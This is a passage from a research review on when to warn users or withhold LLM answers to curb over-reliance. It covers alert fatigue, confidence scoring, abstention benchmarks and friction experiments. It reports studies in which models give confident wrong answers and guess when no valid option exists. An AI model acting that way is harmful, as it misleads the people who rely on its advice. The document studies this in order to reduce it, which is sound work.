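Automatic checks can be assessed in much the same way. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss machines that act on an LLM's output, using a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and judged whether 100 of the plans were valid. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A robot that used these judgements would avoid seven bad plans, but it would need 100 checks and would discard one good plan. If executing a bad plan and discarding a good one are equally harmful, the checks are worthwhile only if the burden of each is less than 6% of the harm from one such error. 
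The checks are also doubtful because the model that wrote the plans may repeat its mistakes when judging them.

### Predicting rejection instead of error

The hardest quantity to obtain is usually q. Products record whether users accepted an answer far more often than whether the answer was right, so acceptance is the easier basis for a targeting rule. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built such a rule for GitHub Copilot, an LLM-based assistant that offers code whenever a programmer pauses.

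Their aim was to save time. Showing a suggestion costs the programmer the time it takes to check it, plus any time she spends waiting for it. If she accepts it, she has to edit the code instead of writing it herself. Copilot should therefore hide a suggestion when the chance that she will accept it is below

(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

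As an invented example, if checking a suggestion takes 10 seconds, waiting takes none, writing the code takes 60 and editing takes 20, Copilot should hide suggestions with less than a 25% chance of acceptance.

In practice the researchers could not estimate most of these times. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they relied on the predicted chance of acceptance alone. They tested the method on past data from 535 programmers and 168,000 suggestions. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. Because the programmers had seen every suggestion, the test does not show how they would have worked if Copilot had shown fewer.

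This filter is a good way to reduce interruptions, but it does almost nothing about over-reliance, because it mostly hides code that the programmer would have rejected anyway. A suggestion with a subtle security hole may look excellent, and then she will probably accept it and the filter will show it. Mozannar and colleagues also found that acceptance is a risky signal for choosing which suggestions to display, because it can favour fragments over complete code and lower the quality of the suggestions shown.

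Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In separate data from 21 programmers, who labelled what they had been doing at each point, a model given these labels predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy, compared with 62% without them. A rejected suggestion may therefore be good code that appeared while the programmer was thinking about something else.

### Repeated prompts and alert fatigue

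The worked example assumes that people respond to the thousandth warning as they did to the first. Long experience in medicine suggests this may be false. Electronic health records interrupt clinicians with alerts about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and clinicians override most of them. Researchers call this loss of response "alert fatigue", but they disagree about its cause. One explanation is overload, in which clinicians miss useful alerts among useless ones. Another is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert the more often they see it.

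*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about 19% of them. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

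These results fit overload. The researchers followed six new reminders over time and found no general sign of desensitisation. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak and then a decline, and many patients later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

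The study was observational and compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot show that an extra reminder causes the lower acceptance. Not every override is a mistake either. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions among the reasons for overriding an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), a study of alerts about genes and painkillers, found that each additional alert was more likely to be overridden. One possible reason is that the alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, when a doctor may already know that the patient tolerates the drug. The paper suggests letting doctors snooze such an alert for a year, which is a simple targeting rule.

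Interviews give more support to desensitisation. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described closing alerts automatically after recognising a title or a colour. A mistake or a new role could make them pay attention again, but the habit tended to return. Some doctors found even quickly dismissed alerts useful, because a glance was enough to make them think. Alerts can therefore have some benefit even when the dismissal rate is high.

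Coding assistants now pose a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask a programmer for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

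These figures come from a developer arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than programmers normally would. People who had already seen 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early, and it is unclear from the published account whether Anthropic assigned the command's position at random. Still, the catch rate was only 17% even before it declined, which suggests that much of the problem was there from the start.

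Users of Claude Code approve some kinds of request more readily than others. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The comparison with single commands is loose, because a plan raises questions of taste and purpose that a command does not, but people evidently push back when a request seems worth their attention. A selective intervention is meant to preserve that attention by requiring it less often.

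Fatigue matters to the cost-benefit rule because it makes each interruption change behaviour less. Suppose the intervention in the worked example becomes half as effective, so that acceptance falls by 10 points for wrong advice and 5 for right advice, while the burden of the interruptions stays the same. The better detector's gain drops from 6 to 1.25, and the threshold rises from 40% to about 47%. If the effects shrink to a quarter of their original size, the detector's gain becomes negative.

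*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) found that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not, so making every prompt quiet and easy to ignore is not an obvious remedy. The paper recommends longer gaps between repeats, or a limit of two or three per visit, and does not support switching the interrupting alerts off. The same approach seems right for LLM warnings, provided someone checks whether they still change decisions, which hospitals often don't do. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), staff acknowledged that their system counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, whether or not clinicians accepted it or patients benefited.

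### What happens as models improve

A more accurate model leaves the detector fewer errors to catch. If the AI in the worked example is wrong in 50 conflict cases instead of 150, the better detector flags 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Only 24% of its warnings are now correct, and the net benefit falls from +6 to −6, although the detector is as good as before. The detector breaks even when the AI is wrong in 10% of conflict cases. A targeting rule that worked well for one model can therefore do harm after an upgrade.

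F(wrong) also falls if the remaining errors are harder to notice, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue. If the intervention lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 10 points instead of 20, the threshold rises from 40% to 60%. A detector may also miss more of these errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that measuring over-reliance becomes more important as models become more capable. That may be true, but it does not mean designers should interrupt people more. As the remaining mistakes become harder to recognise, there is more reason to give users sources or an independent calculation instead of a warning.

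Higher stakes could offset some of this, because people may give a trusted model more consequential work, where each remaining error does more harm. With 50 errors per 1,000 conflict cases, the better detector does as much good as harm if accepting a wrong answer is twice as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The chance of error in a conflict case also depends on the person, so a model's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. Someone who is right 60% of the time disagrees with it in 41 cases out of 100, and the AI is wrong in only 3 of those, or about 7%. An expert who is right 95% of the time disagrees with it in fewer than 10 cases out of 100, but the AI is wrong in half of them. For the expert, intervening in every conflict case would exceed the 40% threshold without a detector, if she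 reacts to the intervention like everyone else. As AI improves, interrupting novices may therefore stop being worthwhile long before interrupting experts does. People and models probably find some of the same questions hard, which would change these figures.

Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a random sample of outputs even when low error rates tempt an organisation to stop checking altogether. They point out that without checks, the organisation would not notice if the model got worse, for instance after an update. They also recommend estimating reliability again whenever the model or the kind of task changes.

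They also consider some errors too serious to leave to a rule based on averages. For these they prefer an independently verified safeguard that works however unreliable the LLM is. In the block-stacking task, a conventional program can check each plan against the rules and the goal, so the robot never carries out an invalid plan even if GPT-4 produces many. For most questions people ask a chatbot, there is no such program to check the answer.

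## Targeting by what the model is doing

The cost-benefit rule depends on q, the chance that a piece of advice is wrong. Many targeting rules estimate q from the AI's own behaviour, so a system can apply them to a user's first question without any information about the user.

Designers mostly look for four signals. The model may have low confidence in its answer. It may give different answers when asked the same question several times. The question may be unlike the model's training data, for instance because it concerns an event after the data ends. Or the model may have done badly in tests on that topic.

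Topic rules flag every question in a field, including those the model answers well. They can still help in fields where the model's confidence doesn't predict its mistakes well. Unfamiliarity is hard to measure directly in an LLM because the training data are vast and usually unpublished, so designers have to use clues such as dates. Most of the research concerns confidence and agreement between answers.

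### Selective prediction step by step

In selective prediction, a model answers only when a score suggests that it is likely to be right. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the costs of errors and rejections. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each of the model's answers a score that should be higher when the answer is right.
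2. Run the model on held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in training. For each possible threshold, count how many answers score above it and how many of those are wrong.
3. Choose a threshold, and withhold any future answer that scores below it.

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In an invented example, a model gets 750 of 1,000 held-out questions right.

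| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers shown | Error rate among answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 800 | 110 | 13.8% | 60 |
| 0.8 | 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 370 |

A threshold of 0.6 removes 140 wrong answers and 60 right ones. Raising it to 0.8 removes another 60 wrong answers but also another 140 right ones, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 removes even more right answers for each wrong one.

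A threshold of 0.8 appears to meet a target error rate below 10%, but 600 answers is a fairly small sample, and the true rate could easily be a little over 10%. To account for this, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence limit for its error rate meets the target.

The penalty for mistakes can also determine the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule in which a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ and an abstention scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − τ on average, so the model should answer when p is greater than τ. With τ at 0.85, one wrong answer cancels almost six right ones.

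They tested the procedure on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open LLM. After the model answered a factual question, they asked it whether the answer was true and compared its scores for the words "True" and "False". They used 500 held-out questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, to convert the difference into a calibrated probability. They also trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google.

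| | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own score, threshold 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 63.2% |
| Trained selector, threshold 0.65 | 41% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| Model's own score, threshold 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Trained selector, threshold 0.85 | 20.9% | 11.3% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

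On TriviaQA at the lower threshold, the selector let through about as many answers as the model's own score did, but fewer of them were wrong. At the higher threshold, the model's own score let through two answers out of 2,000. A score that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly will rarely reach 85% confidence once calibrated.

The thresholds failed on NQ-Open. If the probabilities had still been accurate, a threshold of 0.65 would have kept errors below 35%, but 63% of the answers were wrong with the model's own score and 46% with the selector. The researchers had not recalibrated either one for the new questions.

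These error rates are probably too high, because the automatic grader required an exact match with a listed answer. When the researchers reviewed 62 responses the grader had marked wrong, they judged 40 correct. The sample was not representative, so it cannot be used to correct the table. The drop in performance is still a concern for chatbots, whose users ask far more varied questions than any held-out set contains.

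### Learning to defer

Selective prediction gives every abstention the same value, regardless of what happens afterward. But when an AI is giving advice, abstaining leaves a person to decide alone. In the invented example, the model is right on 70% of the 200 questions that score between 0.6 and 0.8. If people would have followed those answers, withholding them causes 20 extra mistakes when people are right 60% of the time on their own, and prevents 20 when they are right 80% of the time.

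Learning to defer includes the human's errors in the calculation. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes a system with a classifier, which makes predictions, and a "rejector", which decides whether to pass a case to a human expert. Both learn from examples of the expert's past decisions. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the cost of deferring a case is

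α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if the expert is right) + β

where α is the weight given to an expert's mistake and β is the cost of consulting the expert. The system may therefore keep a case on which it has low confidence, because the expert would probably get it wrong too.

The method needs a record of how people decide similar cases without help, and such records rarely exist for the open-ended questions people ask chatbots. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) avoids the problem by treating the human expert as always right, and suggests modelling human errors in later work. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns how accurate the experts are as it runs, using feedback that arrives late and only for some cases.

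### Getting a confidence score from a language model

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) divides the methods for estimating an LLM's confidence into three families:

- Token probabilities: the system uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. This needs only one run but shares highlighting's problem with synonyms. Asking for a verdict of "True" or "False", as Terven and colleagues did, avoids this by putting the whole judgement into one word.
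- Repeated sampling: the system asks the same question several times, with some randomness, and measures agreement. If eight of ten answers are "Paris", the confidence is 0.8. This costs more, and longer answers have to be grouped by meaning first.
- Stated confidence: the system asks the model for a number. This works with any chatbot, but the number is more generated text and may be badly calibrated.

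Researchers often compare these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so scores that are far too high can still have a good AUROC.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. The average AUROC was 0.820 for a measure based on token probabilities, 0.793 for agreement in meaning between repeated answers, and 0.700 for stated confidence.

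Stated confidence did better in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested three mid-sized open reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, on 17 tasks. They also tried a simple average of stated confidence and agreement. The humanities group in the table includes subjects such as law, psychology and business.

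| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 | 0.594 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.668 |
| Average of both, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.654 |
| Average of both, eight answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.681 |

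In each of the three groups, combining the two signals from two answers worked better than using either signal alone from eight. Perhaps stated confidence did better because a reasoning model may try and discard several solutions before it answers, so one run can reveal some of the uncertainty that a simpler model would show only over many runs. In law, a single stated confidence was only slightly better than guessing, so a topic rule may be more useful there.

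The worked example in the previous section shows roughly how good these scores need to be. Its better detector caught 60% of wrong advice and flagged 10% of right advice. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. The worse detector, which did more harm than good, corresponds to about 0.74, and the break-even point is about 0.81. Only some of the combined scores and one single signal in the table reach that level. A weaker score could still break even with a stricter rule for flagging, but it would catch fewer mistakes.

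Asking a model to check its own answer can help or mislead, depending on the questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered 80% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Using self-checking instead of average token probability to choose which answers to give cut the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, self-checking did worse than another score based on token probabilities.

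### How well current models abstain

A model can also abstain without a separate filter. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November 2025 the lowest was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

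A limitation of the rate is that a model could score 0% by declining every question, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, and Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly (68%).

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain at the right times. The researchers gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published rates.

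| | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

When the right answer was available, Astra gave about 34 right and 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Sol gave about 58 right and 42 wrong. Both models come from OpenAI, but Astra answers far fewer questions and makes far fewer errors. Someone who switches from Astra to Sol without knowing this could easily trust Sol too much.

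Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average across the eight models. Wilcox and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have limited sensitivity to whether a valid answer is available. The figure somewhat understates that sensitivity, because a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain whether or not the right answer is listed. Still, Astra chose a wrong option in 26% of cases when no right one was available. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

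Access to documents can change how often a model declines unanswerable questions. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly declined 3.7% of them when it had no search results, and 71.3% when the system looked up documents first. It attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions in both conditions. A designer therefore has to test abstention in the finished product, including its search tools, and not just in the model alone.

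Some questions have no good answer until the user supplies more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much medicine to give a dog and mentions the vet's prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Across 20 datasets that included such questions, false premises and unsolved problems, larger models were hardly better at abstaining from answering than smaller ones. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

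The 20 models in that benchmark are now old. Astra abstained often at a high reasoning setting, so reasoning does not necessarily prevent a model from abstaining, although the Arctic questions were a different kind of test.

### Confident errors and missing warnings

A rule that acts on low confidence misses confident errors. In the invented example of selective prediction, even the strictest threshold lets through 20 wrong answers, and nothing distinguishes them from the 380 right ones.

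Confident errors can be common. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people in a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI models the same questions 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of them. Its most frequent answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose error rate was 48% overall but 36% when agreement was high.

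GPT-4.1 is an older model that does not reason at length, but Ding found similar overconfidence in an exploratory check of newer Claude models. The smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A second model may therefore confirm the first one's mistake, especially if both learned the same misconception.

Selective warnings might make confident errors more persuasive, because a user may take a missing warning as a sign that an answer is safe. If the rule works, she will usually be right. With a threshold of 0.8 in the invented example, 550 of the 600 answers without a warning are correct. But she has less reason to check the 50 wrong answers than if the product had never shown warnings.

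### Confident wording in different languages

A model's wording can also serve as a warning. "I think it's Tarawa" invites more doubt than "It's definitely Tarawa". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models use such phrases and how people respond to them in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*.

The researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to express certainty or uncertainty in each answer. Crowd workers rated GPT-4o's expressions as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers. The overconfidence rate, defined as the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, averaged 15% across the five languages for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o's strongly worded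 answers were slightly more accurate than its other answers, but in the Llama models the strength of the wording was almost unrelated to accuracy.

A separate experiment measured reliance among bilingual people, 45 for each of three languages: French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. On average, they relied on confidently worded replies 65.42% of the time.

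The researchers multiplied the two rates to get what they call overreliance risk. Of GPT-4o's strongly worded replies in English, people relied on 66.34% and 11.26% were wrong, which gives a risk of 7.47%.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strongly worded replies | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
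| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: overreliance risk | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

Making a model hedge may reduce reliance less in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o used mostly weak expressions in Japanese, but people also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese and so is a weaker sign of doubt.

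The measure combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, so it is a projection and not an observed rate of over-reliance. Participants never saw the AI's actual answers and had no chance to notice a mistake. The measure also applies only to strongly worded answers and ignores how common they are. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. With that included, the risk from strongly worded errors is about 3.1% per answer in English and 5.1% in German, a wider relative gap than in the table.

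Rathi and colleagues also included plain replies such as "The answer is...", which gave no sign of confidence or doubt. People relied on these even more than on strongly worded ones. This fits the concern about missing warnings, because the plain replies appeared among others that expressed doubt. LLMs rarely indicate how confident they are unless prompted, so most wrong answers in ordinary use probably have the plain wording that people rely on most.

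### The model's own conduct as an intervention

When a model hedges, asks the user to check something or declines to answer, its behaviour is a selective intervention. The targeting rule is part of the model, so a designer can't simply inspect it or adjust a threshold. But the model's response can suit the problem. In the case of the dog's medicine, asking for the animal's weight is much more useful than warning that the dose may be wrong, because the user's reply makes a correct answer possible.

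Developers can try to produce this behaviour with instructions or training. Instructions alone worked badly in the Qwen3 experiment, where a model told what level of confidence to require still answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. Versions trained with rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones answered between 28% and 46% of the questions, with error rates of 22% to 31%. The separate selector answered 31%, with an error rate of 14.5%. Results varied too much between training runs for Terven and colleagues to establish which reward setup was best. In *AbstentionBench*, a carefully written instruction made models abstain more, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the models' underlying difficulty with uncertainty.

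The case for such training is that many tests score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, which makes guessing the best strategy. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have therefore proposed penalising mistakes. A lower hallucination rate means that users see fewer false statements, but it does not show that they have become better at rejecting those that remain.

There is much less evidence about users. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance when people were looking up information. It also cites studies in which safety refusals frustrated users, though refusing on safety grounds is different from admitting ignorance. In the paper's own experiment, an AI that sometimes abstained made people who considered themselves experts more willing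 to accept the advice it did give, and tended to make everyone else less willing.

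## Targeting by what the person knows

A model's advice may be worth following for a novice but not for an expert. Bhatt and Sargeant include the user's expertise among their criteria for withholding AI help, and other researchers have turned the idea into a rule for targeting interventions at cases where the person is more likely than the model to be right.

### Comparing the person with the model

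Let h be the person's chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and m the model's. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the AI is wrong in a conflict case is

q = h × (1 − m) ÷ [h × (1 − m) + m × (1 − h)]

This is above 50% whenever h is greater than m, so the rule selects the conflict cases where the AI is more likely wrong than right. The best cut-off depends on the intervention. In the earlier cost-benefit example, the mild intervention was worth using when q exceeded 40%, and withholding the advice was better than doing nothing when q exceeded 57%. If the model is right 70% of the time, q reaches 40% for a person who is right 61% of the time and 57% for a person who is right 76% of the time. A warning can therefore make sense even for someone slightly less accurate than the model, but withholding the answer makes sense only for someone more accurate.

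The two chances also have to be for the same type of question. Suppose a person gets 70% of maths questions right, whatever their type. A model also averages 70%, but it gets 95% of calculations and 45% of word problems right, and the two types are equally common. A rule that compares averages would never intervene, because the averages are equal. But the person would get 82.5% right if she followed the model on calculations and relied on her own answers for word problems.

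### Skill, credentials and self-rated expertise

Designers can easily confuse measured skill, credentials and self-rated expertise, because all three seem to distinguish experts from novices. Measured skill is a person's score on questions with known answers. Credentials are degrees, job titles and years of experience. Self-rated expertise is how much a person thinks they know.

Credentials are easy to look up, but they are too broad for many decisions. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites evidence that doctors are more likely to misdiagnose heart attacks in women than in men. A doctor may therefore need help with one patient and not with the next, although her credentials are the same for both.

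Self-ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) considered using people's confidence to estimate their chance of being right, but found no statistical relationship between the two in a small preliminary study. Self-ratings can still help predict how someone will respond to advice, because confident people are harder to persuade. For example, Wolczynski and colleagues balanced their groups by self-rated financial expertise when they tested AI abstention.

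Measuring people's skill gives the most direct evidence of who is likely to be right, but it takes time and works only for questions with an answer key.

### A second button for people who outscore the model

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, used a short quiz to decide who should face friction. They believe theirs is the first study of selective friction on LLMs.

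The 100 participants, all in the USA, each answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions that researchers use to test language models. The questions covered US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, high school computer science and high school biology. The first 20 were a quiz, with five questions per topic. On the other 40, participants could press a button to see which of the four options the model had chosen. After each of these 40, they learned whether they were right and, if they had looked at the model's answer, whether it was right.

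In the friction group, people who scored higher than the model on a topic in the quiz faced an extra step on all ten later questions about that topic. When they pressed the button to see the model's prediction, they got a message with the model's average score out of ten and an estimate of their own score, and had to press a second button to confirm that they really wanted to see the prediction. The control group saw it after one click.

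The answers came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The researchers lowered its accuracy on foreign policy and computer science so that many people would face friction on some topics and few on others. In the table, the quiz score needed to trigger friction follows from the rule and the model's accuracy.

| | Foreign policy | Mathematics | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
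| Model's accuracy | 30% | about 30% | 60% | about 90% |
| Quiz score needed for friction | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| People who faced friction, out of 53 | 42 | 49 | 12 | 0 |
| Participants' accuracy, control group | 40% | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| Participants' accuracy, friction group | 46% | 66% | 58% | 67% |
| Estimate of own accuracy, control group | 35% | 47% | 25% | 40% |
| Estimate of own accuracy, friction group | 47% | 58% | 36% | 48% |
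| Estimate of model's accuracy, control group | 53% | 63% | 58% | 60% |
| Estimate of model's accuracy, friction group | 45% | 57% | 53% | 55% |

In the November 2024 version of the paper, the equation for the rule has the inequality backwards. As written, it would give friction to people who did worse than the model, but the text and the counts of who faced friction imply the opposite. The paper also lists 47 people in the friction group and 53 in the control group, but these numbers are probably swapped, because later counts show 53 in the friction group.

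The friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often in all four topics, and the group's accuracy did not change significantly in any of them. With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a change of several percentage points in accuracy on a topic.

Nobody faced friction on biology questions, so the fall in how often people consulted the model on them is a spillover from friction on other topics. The model was also most useful in biology. It got about 90% of the questions right, while both groups got 67%, so people were already making too little use of its advice.

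Collins and colleagues suggest that people may have concluded from the messages that the model was weak in general, or may have become more confident in themselves. The estimates in the table moved in directions consistent with these explanations, but the changes are small compared with their margins of error. The friction group still believed that the model got 57% of maths questions right, although the figure in the message was about three out of ten. Some people may never have pressed the first button on a maths question, and so never have seen the message. People may also have got out of the habit of asking.

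A lower click rate does not show that people relied on the model more wisely. Participants said they clicked when they were stuck, to check an answer they had already chosen, or out of curiosity. The researchers recorded only final answers, so they could not identify conflict cases or tell whether anyone had needed help. Some of the avoided clicks might not have affected an answer anyway.

The design also combines two interventions, an extra click and information about who does better. Some participants said they avoided the model because the message described the model as usually wrong. Showing both scores without a second button might have worked just as well.

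### How much a five-question quiz can tell

Collins and colleagues acknowledge that five questions may not measure expertise adequately. An invented case shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a person's true accuracy on a topic is 60% and the model's is 70%. She gets friction if she scores at least 4 out of 5, and the chance of that is

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.337

About 34% of the time, the system would give her friction and tell her that she gets 8 or 10 out of 10 questions right, even though she is less accurate than the model. Someone with a true accuracy of 80% would score 3 or less about 26% of the time and wrongly receive no friction. Longer quizzes reduce both errors.

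| Quiz length | Person at 60% wrongly gets friction | Person at 80% wrongly avoids friction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 questions | 34% | 26% |
| 20 questions | 13% | 20% |
| 50 questions | 5% | 6% |

Few people would answer 50 questions on every topic before using a chatbot, so the designer could instead give a short quiz and combine the score with what they know about other users. If the average user gets 55% right, the designer might count that average as ten extra quiz questions, 5.5 of them answered correctly. A score of 4 out of 5 then becomes (4 + 5.5) ÷ 15, or 63%. This is below the model's 70%, so the person does not get friction.

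Misclassifying a person does less harm when she and the model are about equally accurate, because it matters little which answer she follows. Larger mistakes are less common. For example, someone with a true accuracy of 40% would get friction only about 9% of the time with the same model.

A short quiz is least useful when the model is strong. If the model gets 90% right, only a perfect quiz score leads to friction. A person whose true accuracy is 85% would get a perfect score 44% of the time, while a person at 95%, who is more accurate than the model, would fail to get one 23% of the time. Current models do much better on exam questions than the one in this experiment, so a rule like this would rarely apply to ordinary users. It would be more relevant to specialists, or to people with knowledge the model lacks, such as how their own company works.

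### Estimating the person's chance on each case

Ma and colleagues estimated a person's chance of being right on each individual case. Their task was to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts: age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The AI was a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, and was right on 70% of the cases. The method has four steps:

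1. The person judges 20 cases alone.
2. The system fits a decision tree to her answers and turns it into if-then rules.
3. She corrects the rules where they don't match how she decides.
4. For each new case, the system finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers and works out how often her rules would have got them right.

Less similar cases count for less. The estimate is the average, over the ten cases, of

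w × (1 if her rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5

where w = 2 ÷ (2 + distance from the new case). If her rules get eight of the ten right and all ten are identical to the new case, the estimate is 80%. If all ten are at a distance of 2, each w is 0.5 and the estimate falls to 65%, closer to a coin toss.

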